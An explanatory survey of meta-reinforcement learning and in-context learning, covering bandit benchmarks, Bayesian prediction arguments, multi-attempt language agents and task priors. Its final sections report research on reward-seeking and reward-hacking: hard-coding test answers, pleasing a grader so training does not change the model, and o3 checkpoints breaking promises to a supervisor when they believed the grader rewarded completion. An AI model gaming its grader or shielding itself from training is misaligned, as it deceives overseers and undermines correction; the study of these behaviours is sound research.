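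Machines of this kind, with payouts that vary at random, go by the name of multi-armed bandits. They make a good test because theorists have studied them for decades and have strong algorithms to compare with. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index scores each arm by its expected payout plus the value of what a pull would reveal, and it is Bayes-optimal when play goes on for ever and later rewards count for less. In the experiments of Duan and colleagues, each arm paid 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise nothing. These are some of the average total rewards:

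| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins (approximate) | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did about as well as the hand-designed algorithms except on the largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index's choices directly, and it then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one it had learned, but the slow outer algorithm had failed to find it.

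Random tasks with ten situations and five actions gave a similar pattern. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, and the best hand-designed method earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes, RL² fell slightly behind, with 1,913.7 to 1,973.9. Ten episodes are too few to learn how such a task works, so a learner does better by settling early on whatever seems good. RL² was trained for exactly that horizon, and the other methods were not designed for it.

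In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same design. They built on work from 2001 in which Hochreiter and colleagues gave a recurrent network the right answer to each question one step late, so that it could learn a new function with its weights frozen. Wang and colleagues gave their network the last action and its reward instead. In their version, a task lasts one episode, and the program clears the memory after each episode.

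The network trained for 20,000 episodes on two-armed bandits, with 100 pulls in each. Its weights were then frozen, and it was tested on new bandits. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling or UCB, but more than the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so a typical run would have done worse. Without the rewards as input, the network's performance dropped to chance, as expected if the learning happens in the hidden state.

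The learned algorithm also depends on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits in which the two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gives information about both. Standard algorithms ignore this connection unless someone modifies them to use it, but a network trained on such bandits can learn it from experience.

### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

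*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this training should produce near-optimal learners. The argument is simplest for prediction, where the network only receives a sequence and outputs probabilities for what comes next.

Each training sequence begins with a hidden draw. The program picks a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ and generates a sequence $x$ from it. The network sees the sequence but not $\theta$. Its loss is the log-loss, $-\log \pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that its predictions gave to the whole sequence. Averaged over tasks and sequences, the loss is

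$$-\sum_{x} P(x)\,\log \pi(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta).$$

A standard result of information theory states that this average is lowest when $\pi(x)=P(x)$ for every sequence. The best predictor is therefore the mixture of all the tasks, weighted by how often they occur in training. This may look like a fixed average, but its prediction for the next observation changes with the past:

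$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

The weights $P(\theta\mid x_{<t})$ are the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the tasks given everything observed so far. The network never has to compute them explicitly. Among the training sequences that begin with the same observations, each task already occurs in the proportion given by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to learn what tends to come next.

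For example, a network can be trained to predict each toss of a coin from the earlier ones. Each training sequence uses a new coin, whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A coin with chance of heads $\theta$ produces heads, heads, heads, tails with probability $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. Averaging over the uniform distribution gives 1/20, and the same sequence followed by another head has probability 1/30. In 60,000 training sequences, about 3,000 will begin with these four tosses, and in about 2,000 of those the next toss will be heads. After seeing these four tosses, the trained network should therefore give heads a probability of 2,000/3,000, or 4/6.

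In general, after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses the best prediction is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The observed frequency, 3/4, would be a worse prediction, with an average log-loss of 0.654 on the fifth toss of those 3,000 sequences, compared with 0.637 for 2/3. The prior pulls the best prediction below 3/4 because four tosses are weak evidence, and fairly balanced coins also produce three heads in four quite often. If the training coins mostly favoured tails, with a distribution equivalent to having already seen one head in six tosses, the right prediction after the same four tosses would be 0.4. The task distribution acts as the prior even if nobody thought of it as one, and the network would predict less well on coins unlike those in training.

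Not knowing the task adds only a limited amount to the network's total log-loss. The mixture includes the true task with weight $P(\theta)$, so it gives any sequence at least $P(\theta)$ times the probability that the true task gives. Its total log-loss is therefore at most $-\log P(\theta)$ higher than that of a predictor told the task. With a hundred equally likely coins, this bound is about 4.6 whether the sequence has fifty tosses or a million, so the average excess loss per toss shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

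The argument holds only if the network can represent the optimal predictor and its memory can hold whatever the past reveals about the task, which for a coin is the counts of heads and tails. Each sequence must also begin from the same hidden state. Finally, training must reach the minimum of the loss, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

Acting is harder than predicting because the network's choices affect what it observes. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train it. If an expert who knows each task can supply the best actions, the network can learn to predict them. This produces Thompson sampling, which is good but not Bayes-optimal. If only rewards are available, training has to improve the policy while the policy keeps changing the data. This can lead to a Bayes-optimal agent, which balances exploring and exploiting as well as the task distribution allows,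 but the optimisation is much harder. The shortfall Duan and colleagues reported on 50-armed bandits is consistent with this difficulty.

### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind group tested the theory on 14 task distributions whose best solutions can be computed. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, two with exponentially distributed numbers and two with numbers from a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The networks used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that retains information well. The group trained ten networks on each task distribution, each from different random starting weights. Prediction networks trained for 10 million steps and bandit networks for 100 million.

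They first compared the trained networks' behaviour with that of the Bayesian agents over 500 episodes. For prediction, they gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and measured how far apart their probabilities were. For bandits, they compared rewards, since two optimal agents may pull different arms when the arms are equally good. On both measures, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. In the examples they plotted, the match held for 30 steps, ten more than in training. The ten training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour.

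The bandit comparison is slightly less exact because its Bayesian agent used Gittins indices, which are optimal for endless play but only a very good approximation of the optimal strategy in a 20-step game.

Similar behaviour could still come from different internal computations. Theoretical computer scientists compare two machines by asking whether one can simulate the other. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B can be translated into a state of A, the translation still holds after both machines receive the same inputs, and both give the same outputs. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small neural network to translate the states and tested it on new episodes, in both directions.

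When the Bayesian agent was started from a translation of a trained network's state, it gave almost the same outputs as the network. The reverse translation usually produced states fairly close to the network's own, but the outputs often didn't match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. A Bayesian coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter, but a trained network may end up in two different states, and no translation can map the single Bayesian state to both. Training rewards good predictions and doesn't penalise extra detail, so there is little reason to expect a network to store only what it needs.

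The method has two weaknesses. Untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as well as trained ones did, because a large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state for each history of inputs, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from those states. A close match of states is therefore weak evidence about what training did, and the outputs have to agree too. The group also had to compress each network's state from 64 or 512 numbers to between two and four before translating it. When translating in the reverse direction, they set everything outside those few dimensions to its average value, which may account for some of the mismatch in that direction.

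In all 14 cases, the network was also able to represent the optimal agent, and training was able to find it. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM's memory with a window on the last few steps, a short window made performance much worse. A longer window nearly restored performance on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's. The study therefore supports the theory for small problems on which training succeeds, but gives little evidence about what a network learns when training stops well short of the optimum.

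### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models adapt in a similar way. If a user gives a model three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, the model will usually translate the fourth into French, although its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The training that set the weights is the outer loop, and reading the prompt is the inner loop.

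Most language models are transformers, which keep the whole prompt available instead of carrying forward a single hidden state. At each position, a mechanism called attention averages information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on their content. The prompt and the values computed from it serve as the memory.

Ortega and colleagues' argument applies fairly directly to language models, because they also train on log-loss. Each document has hidden properties, such as its language, subject and format, that help predict the next word. A model that minimised the loss would infer these from the text so far, as the coin predictor infers the coin. The main difference is that nobody divides the training text into tasks with known probabilities.

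Clear divisions between tasks may not be necessary. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can arise from a single long stream of data if the learner's memory is limited. A memory with finitely many states must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each return is like the start of a new sequence, and whatever the source is doing at that point acts as the hidden task. Training on a long enough stretch therefore amounts to training on many short tasks. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and warn that engineers can't easily control what such a system learns to adapt to.

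### Two sources of error

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error of an in-context learner into two parts. Suppose a prompt contains some examples $D$ of an unknown function, and the model must estimate the function's value $f$ at a new point. Let $M$ be the model's answer and $\bar f$ the Bayes-optimal answer, which under squared error is the average of $f$ over everything still plausible given $D$. Then

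$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\mid D\big]=(M-\bar f)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D).$$

The average of the first term is called the Bayes gap, and the average of the second is called the posterior variance. Better training can shrink the Bayes gap, but only more examples in the prompt can reduce the posterior variance, which would remain even for a perfect predictor.

For the coin with three heads in four tosses, a model that answers 3/4 instead of 2/3 has a squared gap of $(1/12)^2$, about 0.007. The variance of the chance of heads is about 0.032, so most of the expected squared error comes from having seen only four tosses. After 30 heads in 40 tosses, the variance falls to about 0.0045.

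The split holds for any model. The harder result is a bound on the Bayes gap, which Wakayama and Suzuki prove only for a simplified transformer with uniform attention. This model encodes each example separately, averages the codes with equal weights, and passes the average and the new question to a second network. The order of the examples can't affect its answer. If training uses $N$ prompts with $p$ examples each, the gap is at most of the order

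$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac{1}{N},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of features in each code, $d$ is the number of values in one example, and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the optimal answer varies with the examples. More features reduce the first term but raise the second, unless the training data also grow. The last term depends only on the number of prompts, each of which brings a new task, so longer prompts can't fully replace more tasks.

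Wakayama and Suzuki also allow for several types of task, such as linear and non-linear functions. If examples from one type reliably count as evidence against the others, the uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples. Once this uncertainty is small, the error is roughly what it would be if the model had known the type from the start.

These results assume that the examples are independent once the task is fixed, that inputs and outputs are bounded, and that there are finitely many types of task. The bound on the gap also assumes that the optimal answer varies smoothly and that training finds the best fit to its data. The assumption of uniform attention matters most for language models, since real transformers weight different parts of a prompt very differently and are sensitive to order. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a standard transformer with the GPT-2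 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. The Bayes gap shrank as the number and length of prompts increased. A formula using both number and length accounted for 91% of the variation, while formulas using only one accounted for 3% or less. About three examples were often enough to identify the type of function. The experiment suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on uniform attention, but the model was trained only on that artificial mixture, not on human text.

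### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Language models have not trained on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly, so 4/6 may not be the best answer given the text they did train on. A test has to distinguish an unusual prior, which is allowed, from updates that no consistent set of beliefs could produce.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of the error to the prior. The models' initial predictions about coins were skewed, and explicitly stating a coin's bias tended not to correct them. Given some tosses, however, the models updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires.

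Other tests are less favourable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the fact that if a Bayesian treats the tosses as interchangeable, imagining more data should not change the prediction on average. After three heads in four tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 2/3. If the predictor now generates the next toss from its own probabilities, it gets heads two thirds of the time and moves to 5/7, and otherwise gets tails and moves to 4/7. The weighted average is again 2/3.

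Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Most models passed the test over 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins, and failures were more frequent over 100 further tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with new data than it should have. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

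That is a little too strong. The test shows that the models were not doing Bayesian inference about a coin, but a model that gives some probability to other explanations, such as a deliberate pattern or a text about to change subject, could fail the test and still be consistent. Small errors also accumulate over a long run of made-up tosses, so Falck and colleagues kept the runs fairly short.

The order of the examples gives a more direct test. Independent tosses carry the same information in any order, but language models' predictions often depend on it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that this dependence rules out exact Bayesian prediction and measures the resulting excess loss. The excess loss for one ordering equals that of a predictor that averages over orderings, plus an amount that is never negative. Averaging over orderings therefore can't increase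 log-loss, and the size of the improvement shows how much order sensitivity matters in practice.

Larger models aren't always closer to the Bayesian answer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin tosses, one at a time, and asked for a prediction after each. The larger models were better at telling differently biased coins apart, but they frequently became overconfident, with predictions that moved towards 0 or 1. Small models often stayed too close to one half. The form of the question may explain part of the overconfidence. *BayesBench* asked for the next flip, with heads and tails as the options, and measured the probability the model gave each answer. A model that simply picks the likelier side will look overconfident on that measure even if its estimate of the coin's bias is sound.

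A model can also make a correct prediction while giving the evidence the wrong weight. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a prediction of 1/2, but another head should move the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models' predictions show this difference. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about a coin, followed by new tosses. They then used the change in each model's predictions to calculate how many new tosses the earlier information counted as. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, 64 earlier tosses count as 64, whether the prompt lists them or only gives the totals. For the language models, a list of 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53, and a summary of the same tosses as between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer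 to 64 than the smallest.

This is harder to explain with an unusual prior, because a list and its totals contain the same evidence about the coin. The coin predictors that Mikulik and colleagues trained had to track how much they had seen, since their loss depended on it in every episode. Training on ordinary text probably rewards this tracking much less consistently.

The discrepancy nearly disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first. With the counts written into the context, the models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. They followed the written count even when it was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it and work out its weight from the text each time.

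Written steps can also extend what a network learns from rewards. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer that estimates how much future reward each situation will bring under a fixed policy. They proved that, with certain weights, each step the transformer writes is one update of temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for a situation towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. The error shrinks by a constant factor with each step, down to a floor set by the amount of experience in the prompt. Those weights also minimise a training loss based on temporal differences, so training could in principle find them. The proof covers only a single layer of linear attention and the evaluation of a given policy, not the choice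 of actions. However, Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which full-sized language models also improved over repeated attempts when the prompt included their earlier rewards.

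## What the outer objective rewards on a fixed set of tasks

Suppose that tasks come from a fixed distribution and the learner can't affect which ones it gets. The engineers still largely determine what it learns by choosing how many episodes the outer score covers and which tasks go into the average. They may make these choices for practical reasons, without considering how they affect the trained agent's behaviour. For example, a team may allow three episodes per task because more wouldn't fit in the model's context, and may train on whatever tasks it has available.

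### How many episodes count

The earlier two-lever example also works with whole episodes. The safe option gives a reward of 0.6 in every episode, and the unknown option is equally likely to give 1 in every episode or 0 in every episode.

Over one episode, the safe option is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.5 for the unknown option. Over three episodes, the safe option earns 1.8. An agent that tries the unknown option first earns 3 if that option gives a reward. Otherwise, it earns 0 in the first episode and 1.2 from the safe option in the next two. The average is 2.1, so exploring is better over three episodes.

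Engineers often make later episodes count for less, through a cross-episode discount $\delta$. Trying the unknown option costs 0.1 on average in the first episode. In each later episode the agent averages 0.8 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.2. Over three episodes, exploring therefore pays if

$$0.2\,(\delta+\delta^2) > 0.1,$$

which holds once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.37. With two episodes the threshold is 0.5, and with endlessly many it only falls to a third. Adding episodes makes little difference here if the discount is already below that.

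The result also depends on how often the unknown option gives a reward, which is a property of the task distribution. The table gives the minimum share of tasks in which it must do so for exploring to be worthwhile.

| What the outer score counts | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One episode | More than 60% |
| Three episodes, discount of 0.6 | More than 43% |
| Three episodes, no discount | More than 33% |
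| Only the last of three episodes | Any share above zero |

Under the last of these scores, failure in the first two episodes carries no penalty, so the agent should try even options that almost never work. That is fine in a simulated game, but a robot cook trained this way might ruin two dinners to make the third slightly better.

### Language agents with several attempts

Reinforcement learning for language models usually scores each attempt at a task separately. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, instead gave an agent up to three attempts at the same task and let rewards from later attempts count towards earlier actions. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The next prompt contains the earlier attempts and reflections, so the inner loop runs in the model's context, much as it runs in the hidden state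 of RL². Their method, LaMer, credits an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ with

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \delta^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt. With $\delta=0$, only the current attempt counts. Training also improves the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

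LaMer differs from the lever example in that a trial ends as soon as an attempt succeeds. The agent can't collect the same reward again, so the objective measures how early it succeeds. A first attempt that gathers information is worth making only if it raises the chance of success on the second or third.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a cross-episode discount of 0.6. For each task, ordinary reinforcement learning sampled 24 independent attempts and LaMer sampled eight trials of three attempts each, so both used the same number of trajectories per update. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial must run one after another. The test environments were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated shopping site). The table compares LaMer with the strongest of four reinforcement learning baselines.

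| Environment | Method | Solved on first attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Reinforcement learning | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Reinforcement learning | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

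Within three attempts, LaMer was ahead of the agent trained on single attempts by nearly 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) But on the first attempt it was behind by 8 points on MineSweeper and 6 on Webshop. If each success counts as 1 and nothing else counts, LaMer scores better only when $\delta$ is above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and about 0.33 on Webshop. The agent trained on single attempts is the better choice for someone who needs the task done the first time.

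A higher discount, which gives later attempts more weight, did not always help. A value of 0.6 gave the best results on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 did better on MineSweeper, where the agent has to uncover hidden squares before it can reason about them.

The gains depended on what the prompt contained as well as on the cross-episode return. When the prompt included the earlier attempts but no reflections, success on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, well below the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. With only the reflections, LaMer did slightly better on Sokoban and Webshop, and 6 points better on MineSweeper, than with both reflections and attempts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short reflection gives the model more focused guidance than a long transcript.

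Two later methods use different outer objectives. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, dropped the discount and counted the successes over three attempts at the same game. A trial continues after a success, so an agent that finds a solution early can use it again, as with the levers. Every action in a trial shares the credit for the total, whichever attempt it belongs to. Their method, ORBIT, trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and the tests used two games that the model had not trained on. With Qwen3-8B, these were the success rates on the third attempt:

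| Game | Base model | Single-attempt reinforcement learning | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues also measured exploration by counting the new states an agent visited on its second attempt after failing the first. The ORBIT agent visited 4.7, compared with 4.1 for single-attempt reinforcement learning and 1.6 for the base model. Single-attempt training alone therefore produced most of the increase. ORBIT's large lead on Mastermind, where each guess brings structured feedback, probably comes more from better use of the information the agent has already gathered than from more exploration.

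Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the rewards of three attempts, the total is

$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3,$$

and everything except the last attempt cancels out. The cancellation is exact only without discounting. MAGE trained with a cross-episode discount of 0.6, so an action in the first attempt still gets credit for 0.4 of that attempt's own reward. Even so, the agent started slowly and finished well. Its success rate on Sokoban rose from 41% on the first attempt to 77%, and on Webshop from 66% to 100% by the fifth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that MAGE may trail other methods in the first two attempts, because its objective gives the agent little reason to do well in them.

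The MAGE agent also trained against game opponents that each played a fixed strategy. The agent had to work out which opponent it was facing, so the pool of opponents served as the task distribution. The paper calls this population-based training, although the opponents are never copied or perturbed. In noughts and crosses, MAGE won 67% of final games against a search-based opponent, compared with 60% for LaMer and 41% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

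The same comparison casts some doubt on LaMer's results. In Yang and colleagues' runs, LaMer ended with a lower success rate than ordinary reinforcement learning on both Sokoban (69% against 72%) and Webshop (70% against 80%). Jiang and colleagues found the reverse with the same base model and reinforcement learning algorithm. The model reasoned in writing before acting only in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which may explain the difference, since a model that reasons first may gain less from a second try. The effect of the horizon on exploration follows from simple arithmetic, but its size in a given language model is much less certain.

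### The average over tasks acts as a prior

The task distribution acts as the prior, so two networks trained on different distributions can make different predictions from the same evidence, even when each prediction is the best possible for its network's training.

Suppose one network trained on coins whose chance of heads was uniform between 0 and 1, and another trained on coins whose chance of heads came from Beta(10,10), a distribution concentrated around one half. Training on the second distribution has the same effect on predictions as adding ten heads and ten tails to the observed counts. After both networks see 18 heads in 20 tosses, the first predicts heads with probability $19/22$, or 0.86. The second predicts heads with probability $28/40$, or 0.70, because most of its training coins were nearly fair and a run like this was usually luck.

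The right prediction depends on where the new coin comes from. If it comes from the uniform distribution, predicting 0.70 adds about 0.07 to the log-loss on the next toss. If it comes from Beta(10,10), predicting 0.86 adds about 0.09. The predictions get closer with more evidence, and after 180 heads in 200 tosses they are 0.90 and 0.86.

The rarer a task is in training, the more evidence the system needs before it should adapt to that task. Suppose that 99% of training coins are fair and 1% have heads on both sides. After five heads in a row, the best estimate of the probability of another head is only 0.62, and after ten it is 0.96. The two-headed coin becomes the more likely explanation after seven heads. Halving the share of two-headed coins would raise this to eight, but if training included none, no number of heads would be enough.

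An agent that has to act may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior. Suppose the unknown option pays in only 20% of an agent's training tasks, and the agent's score is its undiscounted total over three episodes. It should learn always to take the safe option, which pays 0.6 per episode. If it then moves to a set of tasks where the unknown option pays in 80% of them, trying that option would earn 2.64 on average instead of 1.8. But the agent never tries it, and the safe option still pays 0.6, so the agent sees no sign that anything has changed. The coin predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees every toss whatever it predicts.

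### Memorising the training tasks

The argument so far assumes that the network has to work out each task from experience. Sometimes it can recognise the task instead.

Suppose there are 100 training coins, with chances of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each coin has a serial number that the network can read. A network that learns from the tosses has an average log-loss of 0.69 on the first toss, which falls towards 0.50 with more tosses. A network that has memorised the bias for every serial number has a loss of about 0.50 from the first toss. The memorising network therefore scores better on the outer objective, but it has no stored bias to use for a 101st coin. Testing it on held-out tosses of the training coins doesn't reveal this problem, because the memorised biases are right for those tosses too, so the test has to use new coins.

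Yin, Tucker and colleagues described this failure in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2020). It can occur whenever a single function solves all the training tasks without using the examples that come with each one. In one of their tests, a network had to estimate how far an object in a picture had turned from its standard orientation. The examples showed this orientation, but the network could instead memorise it for each training object. To prevent this, they penalised the amount of information about the training tasks that the network could store.

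Some sets of tasks can't be solved by memorising. In the sine-wave experiment by Finn and colleagues, the same input had a different right answer on each wave, so the network had to use the examples. Engineers can do something similar in image classification by shuffling the labels, so that "class 1" means cats in one task and horses in the next.

Training on too few tasks causes a related problem even without serial numbers. A network might be trained on only five kinds of coin, with chances of heads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and then tested on a new coin that comes up heads 160 times in 200. A predictor trained on uniform coins would give the next toss a 0.80 chance of heads. The best predictor for the five training coins gives 0.70, because these tosses are about 40 times more likely with a 0.7 coin than with a 0.9 coin, and far less likely with the other three. More tosses in the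 same proportion would only strengthen this wrong answer. With more kinds of coin in training, the nearest one would be closer to the new coin's true chance of heads.

Real networks don't follow the best predictor exactly, and may generalise better or worse than it does outside their training tasks. Tests on new tasks can show which, but studies differ in what they count as new. Lin and colleagues left out larger Minesweeper boards and longer Wordle words, because success on variants of a training game tends to level off quickly and doesn't show whether the agent is adapting or relying on memory. Jiang and colleagues used a milder test, in which the agent trained on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation and then attempted two other kinds. On chores that involved cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81% of the time and ordinary reinforcement learning 58%. On chores that involved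 placing two objects, the figures were 50% and 36%. Both studies found that scoring several attempts helped outside the training tasks, but Lin and colleagues' test games had much less in common with the training games.

### Tasks that change partway through

A task can also change while the learner is working on it, for reasons unrelated to the learner. Suppose a network trained on coins with fixed biases sees 18 heads in 20 tosses. Someone then swaps the coin for one that lands heads a tenth of the time, and the next 20 tosses include two heads. The network has now seen 20 heads in 40 tosses and predicts a 0.50 chance of heads. A predictor that used only the last 20 tosses would predict 0.14, which is much closer to the true value of 0.10.

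Forgetting old tosses makes predictions less accurate when the coin doesn't change. After 200 tosses of the same fair coin, a predictor that uses only the last 20 is about three times as uncertain about the coin's bias as one that uses all 200. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often coins change in the training tasks. If the task distribution includes sequences in which the coin is swapped partway through, the Bayesian argument still applies, and a network trained on enough of these sequences can learn when to discount old evidence. Training only on fixed coins doesn't reward learning this.

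*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of this problem for agents that learn from their context, distinguishes what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is to the agent. Different changes call for different responses. If the rewards change, the agent can still trust what it knows about how its actions work, but not if the controls change. If an old situation returns, an agent that stored its earlier experience only has to recognise the situation, whereas one that discarded it has to learn everything again.

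Outer objectives based on average reward can hide these differences. An agent that is mediocre throughout may have the same average as one that does very well before a change and never recovers from it. Run and Ding argue that neither average reward nor success on held-out tasks is enough to show that an agent adapts to change. They recommend measuring how quickly the agent recovers and how much outdated context misleads it.

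### Strategies that pay in every task

Averaging over many tasks also favours strategies that apply widely. Suppose that each time a strategy earns more reward than usual, training strengthens it in proportion to the difference. In one environment, a local trick earns 0.4 more than usual and a general strategy earns 0.3 more. If the model tries each 1,000 times, the trick gains 400 units of strength and the general strategy gains 300.

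If the same training is spread over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 100 tries and gains 40 units. The general strategy still gains 300 units because training in every environment strengthens it. This holds only if what the model learns about the strategy in one environment carries over to the others.

Variety can make up for a strategy being rare at the start. If the model initially tries the general strategy a tenth as often as the tricks, the strategy gains 30 units and matches them at about 13 environments. If it tries the strategy a hundredth as often, matching them takes about 133 environments. This arithmetic leaves out the extra tries a habit gets as it grows stronger, which would widen any lead it has.

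Many general strategies are harmless or useful, such as reading the instructions carefully and checking one's work. Another general strategy, called reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) will reward, and do it. This resembles the adaptation in the earlier examples, except that the model infers the scoring rule instead of the coin's bias.

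Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. An agent in a boat-racing game got a high reward by spinning in circles. It was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward, so it can't have been seeking one. A coding model might notice that it could pass the tests by hard-coding the answers, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and write a proper solution instead. That model is reward-seeking, even though it does what its designers wanted.

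The link between variety and reward-seeking is mainly a prediction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than the alternatives and still dominate if training is diverse enough. When initial rarity is plotted against training diversity on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly straight. The arithmetic above gives the same kind of trade-off, in which a strategy that starts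 out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments.

The prediction also fits general strategies other than reward-seeking. A model that sincerely tries to do what its developers intend can use that strategy on every task, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader rewards what they intend. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, for instance because a test can be fooled. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that many other motives would lead a model to score just as well. For example, a model might please the grader so that training doesn't change it. Redwood Research sees no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the other motives in this family, and considers it far from certain that training will produce any of them.

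There is some direct measurement of reward-seeking, but it concerns the amount of training and not its variety. The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

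1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy further on artificial documents which state that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents state the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A large difference means that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

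They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test and act accordingly.

The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

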